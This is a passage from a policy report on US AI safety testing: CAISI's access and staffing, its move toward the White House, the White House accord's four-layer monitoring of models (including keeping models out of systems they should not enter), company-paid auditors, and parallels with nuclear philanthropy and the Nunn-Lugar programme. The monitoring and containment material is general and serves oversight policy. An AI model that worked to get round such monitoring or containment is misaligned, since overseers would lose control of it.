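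The companies have reasons to stay in these agreements. They learn things about their models that they could not find out alone, and a developer that withdrew just before a dangerous failure would have to explain why it left. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The government is also a customer, and could make pre-release testing a condition of its contracts. That would be simpler than licensing models, but it would not affect developers that don't sell to the government.

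CAISI can test a model with published weights without anyone's permission, because it can download a copy. It evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and published the results. Access is hardest to get for the strongest American models, whose abilities matter most and which developers use only internally for months.

CAISI also depends on the companies for people. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also been CAISI's acting director. Barring people who have worked at the leading companies would exclude many of those who understand the models best, but if the government hires them, they may be testing the work of former colleagues and hoping to go back. The Drell panel faced a similar problem in nuclear weapons and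 wanted Congress to make it easier for people to move in and out of government.

### The move towards the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help run CAISI six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

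Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money, and they may be right. The office has $10 million and no permanent director, so the rest of the government can easily ignore it. Safety work on nuclear weapons moved fastest when a president wanted it, as with the coded locks that Kennedy ordered.

But the White House has also promised that the United States will lead the world in AI, so a bad test result for a leading American company is awkward for the administration. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry.

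CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which makes its work harder for outsiders to judge. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely certain systems performed. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would help others who tried the same thing. But CAISI could leave out those details and still publish its methods, the number of tasks it set and whether the company fixed the problems it found. Without this information, other developers can't learn from the tests, and customers can't tell which models did well.

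CAISI is no longer the only federal tester. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The three agencies also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and had to design a voluntary framework for such models (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The National Security Agency has far more money and expertise in this field than CAISI. But it also uses software flaws to spy, so it has a motive to keep some of what it learns from a model to itself.

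### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia did, though neither was among CAISI's five partners in May.

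Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to keep the models out of computer systems they should not enter. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports from both.

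On 3 December, members of the president's AI task force met with the companies to agree on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim" to have met to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are in place.

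The accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement that made pollution from Indian factories look lower than it was. The companies will meet regularly to write shared standards, which would give auditors less room for leniency, but Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to slow down.

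One clear advantage of the accord over CAISI is that the companies pay. Six of the richest firms in the world can afford much more testing than Congress has been willing to fund, and steady demand would give people a reason to train as auditors. More audits may also become compulsory. California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, Illinois requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes provisions on independent evaluation. The accord's text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

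Private auditors are least suited to the work that first prompted the exchange between the institutes and companies. A commercial firm can check whether a company monitors its models, but it lacks the classified knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, and its client gains little from paying it to look for the rarest disasters. The dangers named in the accord do not include nuclear weapons or the failure of a model that a military uses to choose targets.

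Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are to build their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. One answer is for auditors to do the routine checks at the companies' expense, while CAISI and the weapons agencies keep the tests that need secret information and repeat a random sample of the auditors' work. Rechecking one audit in ten would cost far less than doing them all, and auditors would not know which audits would be rechecked. None of the accord's four layers gives government testers the access they would need for this, and the administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

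## Foundations and payments to other states

Private foundations have funded research on nuclear dangers since the early 1980s, much of which the American government did not want to fund. In the 1990s, the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union, an effort that a foundation-funded study had helped to start.

### Private grants for nuclear research

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York began a grant programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. The MacArthur Foundation set up its own nuclear programme a year later to encourage research outside government. Over four decades it made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. The average grant was about $275,000, enough to employ a few researchers for about a year.

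Some of the money went to projects that officials in Washington had little reason to support. Carnegie, MacArthur and a smaller donor, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, backed a group of American and Soviet scientists who developed arms control options for Mikhail Gorbachev. The three foundations also helped the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, try out ways to verify a nuclear test ban. In 1986 the council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences put seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration was not seeking a complete test ban, so it had no need to show that one could work.

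Private money was always a small part of the nuclear field. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated it at about $47 million a year, while the US government spent $63.4 billion a year, mainly on the weapons themselves. The MacArthur Foundation gave about $15 million of the $47 million, or 32%. The foundation estimated its own share at around 45%, but that figure covered only money for civil society groups, most of them American.

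### MacArthur leaves the field

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding nuclear work after a last round of $30 million over three years. It made its final grants in 2022, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*.

In 2015 MacArthur set itself the goal of ending production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. It withdrew because its board later decided that there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, as the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* recounts. The quality of most grantees' work had little to do with the decision. The outside evaluation MacArthur commissioned used similar words about the materials strategy, but it was not designed to assess the wider field. Prevention succeeds when nothing happens, so it may be a poor fit for a donor that wants measurable success within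 ten years.

Toma forecast a fairly small drop in total funding. Longview Philanthropy, a newer donor, expected to give around $10 million a year, so losing MacArthur's $15 million would leave a gap of about $5 million from 2024 and a total of roughly $42 million. The loss of about half that some people in the field have spoken of would be plausible only if MacArthur's higher estimate of its share were right and almost nobody replaced the money.

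The total probably understates the damage to particular organisations. MacArthur supported several groups that had few other large donors, and its long, flexible grants let them hire people and try new ideas. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". This may be partly advocacy, since Toma had worked among the donors for years and wanted new ones to join. But Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* found that the nuclear field had the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving, because its base was so small.

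Toma saw one benefit in MacArthur's exit, since a shock like this gives weak groups a reason to merge or close. Donors sometimes keep a favourite organisation alive for years with too little money to do its job. MacArthur also gave grantees about three years' notice and intended some of its last grants to help them find other supporters, which made its exit gentler than a research agency's when a programme reaches its end date.

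The remaining donors have started pooling their money. In 2025 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, joined Longview, Carnegie and the funder PAX sapiens in a nuclear consortium. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, nearly 500 applicants answered the consortium's first call, and 12 of them shared $5.44 million. The number of applicants suggests that many people still want to do this work.

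### Grants for general models and grants for military AI

The big private grants for AI safety go mostly to research on general models. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In February 2025 it offered $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. This is the same amount the Pentagon later announced for AI Forge, and nearly as much as all private donors were expected to spend on nuclear issues in a year. Military users will benefit from some of this research, such as work on why models fail under deliberate attack, but the call was not about weapons.

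In 2019 Open Philanthropy made its best-known grant in the defence field, giving $55 million over five years to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which produces policy analysis on AI and national security. The grant averaged $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISI now gets from Congress.

The Frontier Model Forum started its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers to develop better tests of the most capable models for dangerous abilities, including some that matter to armed forces, such as hacking.

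The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, keeps its military work largely separate from its work on general AI. In 2024 its military work was mostly advocacy for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Staff took part in a West African conference in Sierra Leone and in one in Vienna with delegates from 144 states, according to the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* show that it gave $7.26 million to other charities in 2024, down from $9.20 million in 2023.

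In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for 18 months of work on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). None of the eight institutional grants on the institute's *2025 Grants* page covers military systems, though the institute lists grants from its open calls elsewhere.

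Founders Pledge has made the fullest case for treating military AI as a neglected cause. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Ruhl (2022) argued that the worst dangers come from faster decisions, officers trusting machines too readily, and accidents that escalate between nuclear powers. The published summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, gives three reasons for the neglect. The largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm, the few people who study the strategic risks get even less money, and the most widely advocated remedy, a treaty banning "killer robots", is hard to achieve.

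Ruhl therefore advised donors to pay for research on the strategic risks and for confidence-building measures, modest steps rivals take to avoid misreading each other. He also thought they should start with the few states most likely to build such weapons instead of seeking agreement among all states. This is nearly the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's approach. The two approaches can coexist because a treaty campaign and a quiet meeting of Chinese and American experts need different people, but they compete for the same few donors.

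The Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks has followed Ruhl's advice. In 2025 it made ten grants totaling $1.67 million. The largest, $400,000, paid for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. Others paid for unofficial talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts, and for lessons on AI in a course for arms control negotiators.

| Funder | Amount | What it pays for | Subject |
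|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (as Open Philanthropy) | $40m offered, 2025 | Technical safety research | General models |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m, 2023 | Tests for dangerous abilities | General models |
| Federation of American Scientists grant | $1.5m, 2024 | Policy research | AI with nuclear, biological, cyber and autonomous weapons |
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | $3.2m, 2025 | Policy research by seven groups | Effect of new technologies, including AI, on nuclear risk |
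| Founders Pledge fund | $1.67m, 2025 | Talks, research and training | Nuclear, biological and AI risks between major powers |

The three lower rows total $6.4 million, compared with at least $50 million for the two above them. Only part of the $6.4 million concerns AI, and none of it appears to fund testing of a military system.

Access is a bigger obstacle for foundations than money. A foundation cannot buy a classified recognition model or send its grantees to a jamming range, and most of its researchers lack security clearances. Like AI Forge, it can fund public methods and leave the secret tests to the armed forces.

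Donors are better placed than CAISI to pay for criticism of AI companies. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute convened a panel of experts to grade six AI companies on safety, and it found serious gaps at all of them. CAISI would find it awkward to publish such grades, because it borrows its models from the companies. Donors have also paid for work on the government's capacity. Founders Pledge gave the Institute for Progress $150,000 for a government placement on AI and biosecurity. The institute's researchers also drew up the $84 million estimate for CAISI, but the grant was not for that work.

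Donors can also move quickly, and they claim results. In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner writes that the charity funded US–China talks on AI before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The talks may have helped, but both governments had their own reasons to agree, and the charity does not show that the agreement depended on the talks.

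Private income is also erratic. Donors gave the Future of Life Institute $4.9 million in 2023 and $21.1 million in 2024. It can withstand such swings because the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it a very large sum in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. Most of the groups it supports have no similar reserve.

### A foundation attached to NIST

Some members of Congress want to let private donors support CAISI through its parent body, NIST. The Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, or EPIC Act, would create a non-profit called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement). Congress has already authorised similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and the departments of agriculture and energy.

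The foundation would be outside the government and could accept gifts from anyone. It could spend the money on research, test benchmarks and buildings, or transfer it to NIST, where federal spending rules would apply. It could also pay for guest researchers' stipends, travel and housing, which would help CAISI borrow people from companies and universities for a year. The guest-researcher provision does not cover NIST's own employees, so it would not solve the pay problem that Kratsios described.

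NIST could contribute between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, and the foundation would need a plan to support itself within five years. Sponsors of an earlier version of the bill said that other agencies' foundations raise an average of $67 for each federal dollar, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Fischer unveil bipartisan bill to establish NIST nonprofit foundation*. At that rate, $1.25 million would raise about $84 million, which is also the estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. But the money would have to serve all of NIST, and drug companies have stronger reasons to give to medical research than anyone has to fund tests for nerve-agent knowledge.

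The obvious donors are the companies whose models CAISI tests. Google, one of them, is among the bill's endorsers, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*. The bill has several protections:

- The foundation's rules must limit donors' power to choose how it uses their gifts or who receives them.
- It must publish its donors' names every year, with any restrictions they attached.
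- Board members and staff cannot take part in decisions that affect their own finances or those of an organisation in which they have an interest.
- Commerce Department employees cannot be voting members of the board.

The bill does not stop a developer from giving money that ends up at CAISI while CAISI is testing the developer's next model. A simple remedy would be to spend developers' gifts on fellowships and shared test equipment, and pay testers' salaries with public money. The bill has been before Congress since 2024, and in spring 2026 the Institute for Progress still called its passage uncertain.

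### From a Harvard study to the Nunn-Lugar act

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, some of them in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and nobody could be sure who would control them if the country broke up.

A team under Ashton Carter at Harvard was already studying that question with money from Carnegie. Its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, explained how political chaos could break the system that kept the weapons under control, and recommended that the United States help secure them. The report was part of a wider project by Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. MacArthur had given Brookings $5 million in 1989.

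Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, uses the participants' accounts to reconstruct what followed. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Representative Les Aspin had tried to add aid for the Soviet Union to the annual defence bill, but colleagues saw it as a handout to an enemy, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in mid-November. Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter briefed them, then stayed behind with their staff to draft a new bill. Two days after that he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8.

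Foundations deserve only part of the credit. Nunn had visited Moscow after the coup and was already worried about the weapons when he heard Carter, and Soviet officials came to Washington to ask for help in person. Soskis thinks Congress might have passed something similar without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved within five weeks of the vote. This grant is also easier to remember than the hundreds that changed no law.

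The act let the Pentagon move $400 million from its operations and maintenance accounts in fiscal 1992, according to the Cato Institute. The money was for destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons, moving and guarding those awaiting destruction, and setting up safeguards against their spread. The effort later grew to more than $1 billion a year across the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Carter and his Stanford colleague William Perry joined the Clinton administration and ran the programme from the Pentagon.

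| Destroyed or taken out of service by 2009 | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 768 |
| Launch sites for those missiles | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 651 |
| Nuclear submarines | 32 |
| Bombers | 155 |
| Chemical weapons | 960 tonnes |

The warhead figure counts weapons that crews removed from missiles and bombers, which achieves less than dismantling them. The 960 tonnes of chemical weapons were about 2% of what Russia had declared. The clearest success was in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited some of the largest arsenals in the world and had given up all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. American teams also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994.

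### Did the money free Russia to build weapons?

Critics complained that if the United States paid to scrap old missiles, Russia could spend what it saved on new ones. Russia did deploy a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, in the late 1990s.

How strong this objection is depends on what Russia would have spent anyway. If the United States pays $400 million for projects on which Russia would otherwise have spent $100 million, the payment frees $100 million for other uses, and the remaining $300 million buys destruction that would not have happened. In 1992 the Russian state could barely pay its officers, so the freed share was probably small. It must have grown after 2000, when oil revenue increased the budget.

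The programme's defenders could also point out that Russia received work and equipment rather than cash. The US defence budget paid American contractors to move the warheads to secure sites. The 1991 act also required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to investing its own resources in destroying weapons and would not modernise its forces beyond its legitimate defence needs. The second condition was so vague that a president who wanted to continue the programme could nearly always certify it.

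Access was a more persistent problem. Russian officials did not want Americans inside their most sensitive sites, and in 2001 GAO reported that this was still delaying security work on several hundred tonnes of weapons-usable material. Inspectors could easily confirm that a crane had cut up a bomber, but they could not check the locks on a building they were not allowed to enter. As a result, the sites Russia was most willing to open tended to get the best protection.

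Russia could also change its mind after the money was spent. The Pentagon spent roughly $100 million on a plant to dispose of liquid missile fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. The waste was small relative to spending of more than $1 billion a year, and a firm written commitment from Russia might have prevented it.

### When the other state says no

In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement on the same terms, saying in effect that it could now pay for its own security and no longer wanted to open its sites. The agreement lapsed in June 2013, and a narrower one covered some nuclear work. Relations worsened further after Russia seized Crimea, and at the end of 2014 Russian officials told the Americans that they would refuse most of the remaining help with guarding nuclear material. Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, thought in *Brief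 Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015) that both countries might one day find the programme useful again.

The programme's removal of warheads and missiles lasted, but fences, cameras and guards need money every year, and after 2014 outsiders had little way of knowing whether Russia was providing it. A payment to a rival is therefore safest when it buys something permanent while the rival is still willing to cooperate.

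Friendly governments can also fail to agree on safety assistance. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons or spy on them, and American lawyers doubted that the United States could legally share its coded locks.

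A government that wanted to pay for a rival's AI testing would meet the same suspicion that Nunn and Lugar did. Their programme also left Russia with fewer weapons, whereas better testing could make a rival's drones more accurate, and American senators would be unlikely to vote for that. Help limited to preventing accidents, such as methods for keeping a drone inside its assigned area or testing whether an AI tool for nuclear warning raises false alarms, would be easier to defend.

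Published tools avoid the need for consent. Any armed force can download Armory, DARPA-funded software for testing models against deliberate attack, without admitting a foreign inspector or explaining its reasons. The United States would probably never find out whether Russian or Chinese testers had used it.
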